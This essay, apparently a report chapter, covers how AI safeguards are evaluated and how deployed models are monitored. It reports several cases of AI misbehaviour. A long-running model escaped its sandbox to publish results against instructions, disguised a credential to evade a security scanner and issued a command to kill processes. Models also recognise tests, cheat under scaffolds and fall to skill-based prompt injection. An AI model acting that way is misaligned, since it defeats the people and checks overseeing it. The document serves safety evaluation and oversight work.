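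The opposite mistake is to credit a filter with refusals that the model would have given anyway. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests on its own and 97 with a filter added. A report might say the filter achieves 97% protection, when it added only two refusals. The title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) gives three values for a safeguard's own share of the refusals credited to it. The paper points out that critics of safety tests usually ask whether the attack was strong enough. A stronger attack doesn't correct this error, because the test still credits the safeguard with the model's refusals. Testers can correct it by running the same requests with the filter off.

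Averages also don't show whether two safeguards miss the same attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) publishes the results for each harmful behaviour, so readers can count the overlap. It also publishes the attack prompts, on the grounds that nobody could reproduce or audit the measurements without them. Publishing this material also helps attackers, which is a reason for a developer to share such material only with auditors.

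A perfect score can depend on how the testers ran the system. *False Floors* (2026) includes a test in which attackers hide instructions in a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. Without a protective policy, the attack succeeded in 47% of 360 comparable runs. With each of four policies, including "ask_user" and "no_network", no attack succeeded in 130 runs. By the usual calculation, that result puts an upper bound of about 3% on the attack success rate under each policy.

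The protected runs used a different execution mode from the unprotected ones, so the mode might have stopped some attacks. When the paper compares only runs in the same mode, 10 informative runs remain, and the upper bound rises to 31%. The zeros also rely on a single automated judge, and nobody verified that the software enforced the policies. If "no network" was only an instruction to the model, a later model might ignore it.

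*False Floors* is mainly about services that route each request to one of several models, much as Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8. An attacker who can influence the text the router reads may be able to choose which model answers, and will choose the weakest. For any safeguard that relies on a model recognising something, the paper recommends that developers report a success rate for each attack template instead of one average, because an average of 2% over 50 templates might mean that one template works every time. The experiments don't cover routing based on tool permissions or on the authenticated source of a file, and the paper says such routing may well be sound.

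### Attempted and completed harm

An instruction that gets past a safeguard doesn't always lead to harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measures bypasses and harm separately for agents that act in a physical or simulated space. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the safeguard never intervenes, and the hazard success rate is the share in which the harmful outcome happens.

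Suppose testers give a household robot 200 dangerous instructions, such as putting a fork in the microwave. The safeguard lets 40 through, but the robot is too clumsy to complete 30 of them. The bypass rate, which counts instructions the safeguard let through, is 20%, and the hazard success rate, which counts those the robot completed, is 5%. If the developer then installs a more dexterous robot that completes 36 of the 40 tasks, the hazard success rate rises to 18%, although the safeguard hasn't changed. A developer that had reported only the first robot's hazard success rate would have credited the safeguard with preventing harm that the robot was too clumsy to cause.

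The benchmark tests different safeguards on the same agent, so it compares them fairly. It also includes safe instructions and measures how much each safeguard slows the agent down. The hazard rates apply only to that agent, so a developer with a different agent would have to measure them again.

The people around a system can also change the result. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a review of research on protecting young people, draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. A system can work as its designers intended and still be unsafe in a setting they didn't design it for. Children may also try to get around the safeguards meant to protect them. None of the papers in the review tested a safeguard after its users had a chance to adapt to it.

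The subject of the request matters too, because companies protect against some kinds of misuse far better than others. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives this as the reason a model can look very robust in its system card, yet people still post toxic answers from it soon after release.

### What scaffolds did to six models' scores

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, object to drawing conclusions about deployed systems from models' scores on fixed inputs. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much scaffolds change such scores. He gave six leading models, all in versions from February 2026, questions from four safety benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly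 and through three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers.

| Scaffold | How it works | Average change in measured safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and actions | −0.8 percentage points |
| Multi-agent | Several calls to the model share the work | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | It splits the question among "workers" and then combines their answers | −7.3 points (95% interval −8.1 to −6.4) |

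Before the experiment, Gringras registered that he would treat a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if their results were within two points of each other. The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds met that criterion. With map-reduce, the models gave about one more bad answer for every 14 questions than with direct use.

Part of the explanation is that many of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it divided a question. For example, a question might ask which of two applicants is bad at maths, with "not enough information" as one of the options. A worker that isn't given this option has to produce it unaided. Another call to the model, which is given the options, then has to turn the workers' free answers into a choice. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 had recognisable option markers before the split. After it, no worker position received more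 than five questions with markers.

The question format has a large effect on scores even without a scaffold. On otherwise identical questions, open-ended answers scored 4.8 points higher than multiple choice for bias and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy. Gringras scored multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option and open-ended answers with an AI judge, so the gap doesn't show that the models became safer without the options. But since the open-ended format raised these scores, the missing options can't fully explain why map-reduce lowered them. A likely cause is the step that turns free answers back into choices.

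The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These two changes average to a one-point increase, so someone who saw only that average might conclude that the scaffold hardly matters. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration separately.

Gringras found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The small effect of scaffolds may not hold in general, since he also cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model. Questions with short answers also can't show what a model does when a scaffold gives it real work. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks with a ReAct scaffold and, according to the news site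 Forkast, found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated that way.

Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined score would rank models by safety across the benchmarks. The estimate was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The combined score could therefore be nearly useless or very good, and he advises against basing a release decision on it.

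The study has weaknesses, most of which Gringras reports. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, although the map-reduce result holds when he excludes that model. He replaced his original sycophancy questions after realising that they didn't measure a safety property. Using a simple keyword check for refusals instead of the AI judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. None of the benchmarks involved a jailbreak, so the study leaves open how scaffolds affect resistance to attackers.

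### When a model can recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen cars switched to a low-pollution mode during laboratory tests. The tests measured emissions in that mode correctly, but drivers never used it, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* uses the case to illustrate how a test can fail when its subject responds to being tested.

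Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers can measure it by showing the model a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asking which is which. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", although a model may suspect a test without writing it down. With access to the model's internal activations, they can look for a pattern that accompanies test-like inputs, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. The last method most directly checks whether awareness affects the test result, which is still valid if the model recognises the test but behaves as it normally would.

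The damage is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let p be the failure rate in real use, and let s be the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason. If failures would otherwise be equally common in all cases, the test will show a failure rate of

(1 − s) × p

With 520 clean prompts, the upper bound on the measured rate is 0.57%. If s is 30%, the bound on the rate in real use rises to 0.82%, which is tolerable. If s is 90%, it rises to 5.7%, and if s is 100%, the test provides no bound. The simple case may also be too optimistic, because the situations that elicit harmful behaviour are often the most contrived ones in a test and so may be the easiest to recognise as tests.

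More realistic tests should lower s, but *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that realism can't solve the problem completely, because even a fake deployment is still a test, at least in the sense that it can't be allowed to cause real harm. If a developer checked that a model behaves the same in a fake test and a fake deployment, a capable model could recognize both as tests and misbehave only in a true deployment.

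The same post suggests a way around this. The developer would argue that the two fakes are easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment, and show that the model can't tell the fakes apart. If the model fails at the easier task, it should fail at the harder one. The argument is weakest in its claim that the fakes are easier to tell apart. A developer can make them differ in obvious ways, but it can't list every clue that distinguishes a real deployment, such as a payment that really goes through.

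nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, made a related complaint about the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model in 2025. While reading it, the pseudonymous writer kept wondering whether a deceptive and misaligned model would have produced the same observations. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but said that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card. In terms of likelihood ratios, the complaint is that the ratio was close to 1.

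A developer can reply that it didn't rely on the alignment tests alone. If a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm by itself, the developer can tolerate some uncertainty about its intentions. I think this is the best reply available, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

Experience from real use can also provide evidence about a model's safety. When Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in 2025, it found worrying behaviour from all of them in simulated environments, though none was "egregiously misaligned". It was somewhat reassured that the models had already been in use for some time. This evidence doesn't depend on a model mistaking a test for reality. But it shows only that nobody noticed a major surprise, and a new model has no such record at release.

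### Choosing the version that passes

Developers save many snapshots of a model during training and can choose which one to release. If they use a safety test to choose, a pass on that same test is weaker evidence than it seems, even if no snapshot recognises that it is being tested.

Suppose a test passes 20% of unsafe snapshots and 95% of safe ones. Someone who starts with a 50% chance that a snapshot is unsafe, and sees that single snapshot pass, should lower the chance to 17%. Now suppose the developer tests ten snapshots and releases one that passes. If all ten are unsafe and their results are independent, at least one will pass 89% of the time. If all ten are safe, at least one is practically certain to pass. Someone who hears only that the released snapshot passed should lower the chance that it is unsafe only from 50% to 47%.

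Snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so their results aren't fully independent, and the effect is probably smaller than it would be if they were. But the problem could also be worse, because a developer that keeps adjusting its training until the model passes the test may end up with a model that has learned what the test looks like. The developer could help readers by reporting how many snapshots it tested and how many failed. If eight out of ten failed, readers would have strong reason to doubt the two that passed.

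A developer should prefer a snapshot that passes to one that fails, and a test can be very useful for guiding development. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes this use from certifying a finished system. It points out that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot and see what happens, whereas a regulator often needs evidence before release, from companies that have reason to optimise for it. For certification, the developer would do better to keep a separate test that played no part in training or selection, and to use it once.

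### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests less artificial by starting from real user conversations. To test GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final answer to each. An automatic system then labelled the new answers. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns would be marked as potentially violating its harassment policy, before any other safeguards acted.

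On a set of deliberately difficult prompts about harassment, GPT-5.5 gave disallowed answers 17.8% of the time, about 300 times the rate in the replayed conversations. The rates differ because the difficult set collects cases that earlier models handled badly, while the replayed conversations resemble ordinary traffic. The lower rate is far more relevant for estimating how often users will see such an answer. It is of little use for predicting how the model will respond to attackers, because they adapt to the new model's replies.

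OpenAI can check the method by having GPT-5.4 rewrite its own old answers and comparing the failure rates with those of the originals. The rates would match if the replay were perfect, but they didn't always. OpenAI describes some of the biases as significant and the method as experimental. Its earlier research suggested that replays could predict whether a failure rate would rise very sharply, which is a more modest claim than predicting the rate itself.

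Agents are harder to replay because they change the systems they work on. If the original agent deleted a file, the new one needs a workspace where the file still exists, and OpenAI doesn't want an untested model to act on live systems. It therefore built a simulator that generates the tools' responses, using the state of the code at the time and the record of the original run. To measure realism, it asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to identify the real run in pairs of original and simulated runs. The model was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is encouraging, although another model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

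OpenAI used the simulator to replay its own staff's coding sessions and graded the misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, mostly in minor ways such as treating existing work as its own or changing code when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases, and neither reached level 4. OpenAI considers these results more informative about use inside the company than about public use, where the tasks differ.

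### Checking a test with known faults

Researchers can check whether testers are able to find a hidden flaw by training a model to have one and not telling them what it is. The laboratory that tested Volkswagen's cars could have checked its own test in a similar way, by running it on a car it knew to be rigged. If the testers miss the planted flaw, their clean result on another model deserves less trust. If they find it, that result deserves more trust, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

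A developer can also check the program that grades a test. The monitor that graded OpenAI's replayed coding sessions caught 100% of the sabotage attempts in one collection and 99.1% in another. OpenAI then ran it ten times on each of 21 real internal transcripts that people had rated level 3, and it rated them level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. Ten runs on each of 21 transcripts are much less informative than one run on each of 210 different transcripts would be. People had already noticed the problems in these transcripts, so the monitor may do worse on problems that nobody has noticed. On 63 borderline cases, it gave a rating of level 3 or higher only 69% of the time.

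OpenAI then tested how the monitor would handle misbehaviour that its instructions didn't cover. For each known example, OpenAI removed the relevant category from the instructions and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as at least level 2, but it rated fewer than half of them as level 3. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, so they might never see most of the serious cases of an unfamiliar kind. The company is developing further stages to bring unusual cases at levels 1 and 2 to reviewers' attention.

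OpenAI reports that the replayed sessions revealed no new kind of severe misalignment, but the monitor that graded them tends to underrate such misalignment, which weakens this evidence. People reviewed groups of flagged sessions, including less severe ones, that covered 86.4% of what the monitor had flagged, so they had some chance of spotting a serious case that the monitor had graded too low.

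## What can monitoring of a deployed model see?

OpenAI's replayed sessions could only imitate the work its staff had done. After release, real people use the model with their own files, tools and intentions. Monitoring this use can reveal failures that no tester thought of, but only if the developer has a record of what happened and a person or program recognises the failure in it.

### Eight sources of information

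Suppose the company has released its writing assistant. A fraudster asks it for a fake bank message, and a classifier blocks the draft before he sees it. He rewords the request, and this time the classifier lets the draft through. That night a slower program rechecks the day's conversations and flags his, and a human reviewer closes his account the next morning.

Other, more careful fraudsters open forty new accounts and use each to ask for one polite payment reminder. No single request looks suspicious, but a program that compares the accounts finds nearly identical wording in all of them. A weekly summary of how customers use the assistant shows a growing number of requests about unpaid parcel fees, a scam the company had never considered. An employee who reads 300 randomly chosen conversations finds that the classifier misses fake messages in Polish.

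The company also receives reports from outsiders. A customer complains that her draft contains a link she didn't ask for, which turns out to come from a prompt injection. A researcher submits a jailbreak for a reward. A bank calls because dozens of its customers have received the same fake message.

| Method | What it needs to record | How fast it can act | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
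| Classifier during the conversation | Only the current exchange or session | Before the answer arrives, or between an agent's actions | Content like the examples it learned from |
| Review of flagged logs | The conversation and the account | Hours or days | Misuse that takes judgement to identify, if something flagged it |
| Analysis across accounts | Many conversations, linked to accounts | Once enough of the pattern exists | Coordinated abuse made of harmless-looking parts |
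| Usage summaries | Conversations, until a program has summarised them | After each run | Common uses that nobody expected |
| Random audit | Whole conversations, including unflagged ones | Days | Frequent failures that the classifiers miss |
| User reports | The conversation in question | When a user complains | Bad answers that users notice and object to |
| Bounty | A method that the developer can reproduce | After the developer confirms it | Jailbreaks that finders choose to hand over |
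| Victims' reports | Evidence at the victim's end, and logs to match it with | Usually after the harm | Harm outside the conversation |

The speeds are rough, but there is a trade-off between speed and the amount of evidence used. A classifier can stop an answer because it runs immediately on the data available at that moment. Comparing forty accounts takes stored data and time, so some of the messages have already been sent when the comparison finishes.

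Developers combine these methods. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's misuse investigators, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user was. They ban the accounts, and the company uses the findings to improve its classifiers. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cybersecurity, and it later analyzed those accounts and extended what its probes look for. The count includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it doesn't show how many others there were.

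### Summaries of a million conversations

Nobody can read millions of messages a day, and most users wouldn't want anyone to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built to study usage without having staff read the conversations. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
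2. A program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details, and another model removes any group whose description still contains some.
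5. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something as specific as mass-produced text for search engines.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so a developer can afford to run it often. The test measured how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. Recognising misuse is harder, because a fraudster can ask for a payment reminder in the same words as an honest accountant.

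Clio is much less private when Anthropic uses it to look for misuse than when it produces public statistics. In misuse investigations, Anthropic skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Investigators have to trace accounts to ban anyone, and a group they are looking for may contain only three accounts. Even the version that produces public statistics has no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the output from 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that several layers of protection could still fail together.

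Clio contributed to safety mainly by revealing coordination between accounts. In one case, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts belonged to one network of automated accounts and removed it. A test with a fixed list of harmful requests could hardly have found this network, because none of the individual requests was harmful.

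In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it also used Clio to look for risks that its red team had not anticipated. Before that year's US elections, it used Clio to look for political misuse. Most of what it removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules prohibit, rather than anything more elaborate.

Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns that many conversations share. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. Anthropic therefore combined Clio with classifiers and hierarchical summarisation in its 2025 misuse investigations. Hierarchical summarisation condenses individual exchanges and then summarises the summaries.

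The patterns have become much larger since then. Between May and July 2026, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from over 3,500 accounts that it judged fraudulent. The exchanges were meant to collect Claude's answers for training other models. The accounts averaged about 43,000 exchanges each, and many of these may have looked like ordinary questions.

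### Random samples, complaints and tips

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations learn nothing about what the classifier missed. Tamkin and colleagues therefore had a model score each conversation in a random sample for concerning content, then compared the scores with the classifiers' flags for each group of conversations. The scores and flags broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they had wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

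This comparison treats the scoring model as correct, so it can't reveal anything that both systems miss. A random sample is also likely to miss rare misuse. If misuse occurs in one conversation in a million, a sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a case.

User complaints cover only the problems that users choose to report. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, collected the views of more than 250 workshop participants, one of whom expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Unhappy users are a good source of information about needless refusals and bad advice, but complaints are unlikely to reveal successful jailbreaks, because those users got the answer they wanted.

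Bounties give people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them, and the developer then has to decide which reports are urgent. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. It promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms that a reported jailbreak is of the most severe kind.

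Victims can report harm that never appears in a chat log, but they may not know that an AI model was involved or whose it was. The NIST report quotes a participant who still didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Another said that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Developers are therefore likely to hear about the more newsworthy incidents this way.

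### What OpenAI's evaluations missed

Monitoring can also catch failures that involve no attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which the company gave to some of its staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment in which they run, but this one often kept trying to get out.

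In one case the model was working on a public benchmark in which participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and at least six later record-setting entries cite it.

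In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login credential, so the model disguised the credential. It stated in its reasoning and to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner. Anyone who read the whole session could have seen the problem, but a check on each separate action could miss it.

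OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reads the entire sequence of actions. The monitor can halt the session, and it alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. Leaving that decision to the user could be a weakness, because the user may be the person who most wants the task finished.

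OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It gives no numbers, and the rating seems generous for one of its examples, in which the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on the machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI has since restored access for only a small group of users, and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

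Still, unlike OpenAI's earlier evaluations, the monitored trial gave the model long tasks, real tools and obstacles that nobody had designed as a test. The company found the problems while only a limited group had access, and the damage could have been greater if it had started with a public release.

### One blocked request and the network behind it

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application, according to Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell*. The research was meant to find changes that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described civilian researchers but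 named a military institute as the host laboratory.

Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of life scientists in a country where Claude isn't available. The reseller disguised where its traffic came from and used a channel on which Anthropic retained no data. When Claude refused a prompt, the reseller's system automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model.

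A stress test would have counted the blocked request as a success for the safeguard. The investigation showed that the researchers may have got the help anyway, because another company's model could have provided it. It also found the dozens of other users, whom a classifier judging one request could not have found.

Anthropic banned the accounts and had partners take down the relay, but the operator returned within days under new identities. Within weeks Claude was helping to edit write-ups of the same research. The write-ups now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain of function. Anthropic admits it can't be certain what the research was for. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told reporters that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon "in a comic book kind of way", according to The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance*.

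Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report involved Fable 5 or the related Mythos models. The safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about nine weeks of the period the report covers, and the finding includes only misuse that Anthropic identified.

### What lies out of view

The reseller exploited two of the main blind spots. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer keeps neither the prompts nor the answers once the model has replied. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can reread the conversation later or compare it with others. And once the reseller sent a refused prompt to another company, Anthropic could at best see the refusal in its logs.

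People can deliberately split up a task. A fraudster might ask one service for a letter layout, another for a polite payment reminder and a third for help with bulk mailing. Each request is harmless, and no provider sees all three. If he uses three accounts with the same provider, its investigators can connect the requests only if the accounts share something, such as a payment card or a turn of phrase. Providers could share information with each other, but participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents. According to the report, privacy law and commitments to business customers can also prevent them from sharing logs.

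An account may also belong to someone other than the person using it. Anthropic describes criminals who stole the keys companies use to access AI services, and used one key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. The developer's records would link that activity to a legitimate customer. Even when the customer is honest, the developer may see little about the people using its model. A company that builds a travel app on the model knows its users, but the developer may receive only the app's requests.

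The developer of an open-weight model may have no records of its use, because whoever runs a copy also controls the logs. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer's report that it knows of no misuse of its open-weight model is very weak evidence that misuse is rare, because the developer would probably know just as little if misuse were common.

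Even perfect records of a conversation mostly don't show the harm that follows it. A log may contain working malicious code without showing whether anyone ran it. Developers do sometimes learn the outcome. Anthropic says that a group in Yemen used Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and then test-fired it, apparently without success. But a developer probably finds out only if the users come back to discuss what went wrong or an outside source reports it, and users whose attack succeeded have less need to come back.

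### Thirty days of records for Fable 5

Anthropic closed one of these gaps for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, the company stores for 30 days all prompts to and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. It does this because some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work.

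The rule affects organisations that had negotiated zero retention, perhaps because they handle medical records or legal advice. They must now accept storage for these models or take Anthropic's offer to stay with older ones on the old terms. Anthropic concedes that the rule carries "real costs" in its dealings with customers. Nothing changes for people with ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

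No Anthropic employee has access to the stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in cases such as an automatic flag, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged the conversation or the law requires it to keep the record. On Amazon's and Google's cloud services, the data stay with the cloud provider.

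These controls reduce the risk of casual snooping, but customers still have to trust Anthropic with data it previously didn't store. The research firm Forrester points to another risk in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, calling safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". A government could demand records that Anthropic has kept, but not ones it has deleted. Almost all the customers affected have done nothing wrong, since Anthropic has to store everyone's traffic to find the few who misuse its models.

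Keeping data for thirty days is long enough to catch an attacker who sends hundreds of prompts in an afternoon, but it is less useful against a patient one. Someone who divides a task into ten innocent-looking requests and sends one every ten days will finish in three months, and Anthropic will never hold more than three or four of them at once unless its systems have flagged the earlier ones. Keeping data for a year would help with such cases, but it would intrude much more on users' privacy.

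The rule would not have exposed the reseller's traffic either, because it covers only the most capable models. Nearly all the misuse in the September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, for which eligible customers can still have zero retention. There is a reasonable case for starting with the models that could do the most damage, but a channel like the reseller's remains possible on the models where Anthropic has found most of the misuse.

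### Official guidance and legal duties

Developers have little official guidance on monitoring. Rao and colleagues held the workshops and reviewed 87 papers, and concluded that best practices and validated methods are still "nascent". They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Most of the rest of the report documents gaps, including the lack of agreed measures, thresholds for action and a common way to report incidents. Participants disagreed even about basics. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and there was no agreement on who should do the monitoring.

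Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of one, and sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

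Since 2 August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", have had a separate duty under Article 55 to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The duty applies to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A jailbreak that nobody used would not count, and OpenAI's unwanted GitHub submission probably wouldn't either. The duty to report therefore mainly covers harm that happens after a conversation, and a developer's own logs are least likely to show that harm.

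## How many failures can monitoring miss?

Even when a developer has complete records, a monitor may flag nothing either because nothing went wrong or because it missed the failures. To judge how strongly a lack of flags suggests that nothing went wrong, the developer needs an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags.

### What zero alerts rule out

Suppose the company with the writing assistant monitors N conversations and gets no alerts. Let r be the share of conversations in which a fraudster obtains a fake bank message, and let s be the monitor's sensitivity. Each conversation then has a chance of r × s of setting off a correct alert. The rule of three, which turns a clean test into an upper bound, limits this product to about 3/N, so the bound on the failure rate itself is

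r ≤ 3/(N × s)

For a million conversations and a sensitivity of 90%, the bound is 3.3 failures per million. At 10% it is 30 per million, and at 1% it is 300. If the monitor can't detect the failure at all, s is zero and there is no bound, however many conversations it has checked.

A single value of s can hide a kind of failure that the monitor never catches. Say the monitor catches 95% of fake messages in English and none in Polish, and one fake message in ten is in Polish. Its overall sensitivity is 85.5%, which gives a bound of 3.5 per million. But fraudsters who notice that Polish messages get through will switch to Polish, and the sensitivity will fall towards zero. The company would then see fewer alerts while the fraud continued or grew.

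### A hundred cases in a hundred million

Most monitors also raise false alarms, and in a large service these can outnumber the real cases enormously. Suppose 100 of 100 million conversations are harmful, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 100,000 | about 100,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 99.9 million | about 99.9 million |

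About one alert in 1,100 is real. Reviewers with time for 1,000 randomly chosen alerts would find 0.9 real cases on average and would have a 41% chance of finding none. At five minutes per alert, reading them all would take about 8,300 hours.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is too high for half of the alerts to be real. For that, the monitor could flag only one harmless conversation in 1.1 million. Anthropic's newer classifier system as a whole refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, it would stop about 50,000 conversations in this example, and reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours.

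The s in the formula has to describe the whole process, including the reviewers. If they read 1,000 of the 100,090 alerts, the process catches about 0.9% of the harmful conversations, even though the monitor flags 90% of them. If the reviewers find no harmful conversations, the developer can rule out only totals above about 330.

Adding a second stage can therefore help even if it lowers the monitor's sensitivity. Suppose a slower program rereads every alert and keeps 80% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones. It passes on 72 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, few enough for the reviewers to read them all. Together the two programs miss 28 harmful conversations, up from 10 with the first program alone, but the reviewers see 72 real cases instead of about one.

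Benchmark scores are often poor predictors of how a detector will perform under these conditions. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of prompt-injection detector and found that none was best in every setting. It notes that harmless prompts often dominate real traffic, so even a modest false positive rate can make a safeguard unusable. A common score measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts across all possible thresholds. A detector can do well on that score and still miss many attacks at the strict threshold a large service needs.

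### Auditing what the monitor didn't flag

In the example we know that the monitor missed ten cases. A real developer has to estimate the number, most obviously by reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If a sample of 10,000 contains nothing harmful, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. In 100 million unflagged conversations, that allows up to about 30,000 missed cases.

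The audit therefore provides almost no information about the monitor's sensitivity in this example. Given the audit result and the 90 cases that the monitor caught, sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.3% (90 out of 30,090) to 100%. Only about one in 1,000 audits with a sample of 10,000 would find any of the ten missed cases. The same audit is much more useful for common failures. If the monitor were missing 100,000 cases, the sample should contain about ten of them.

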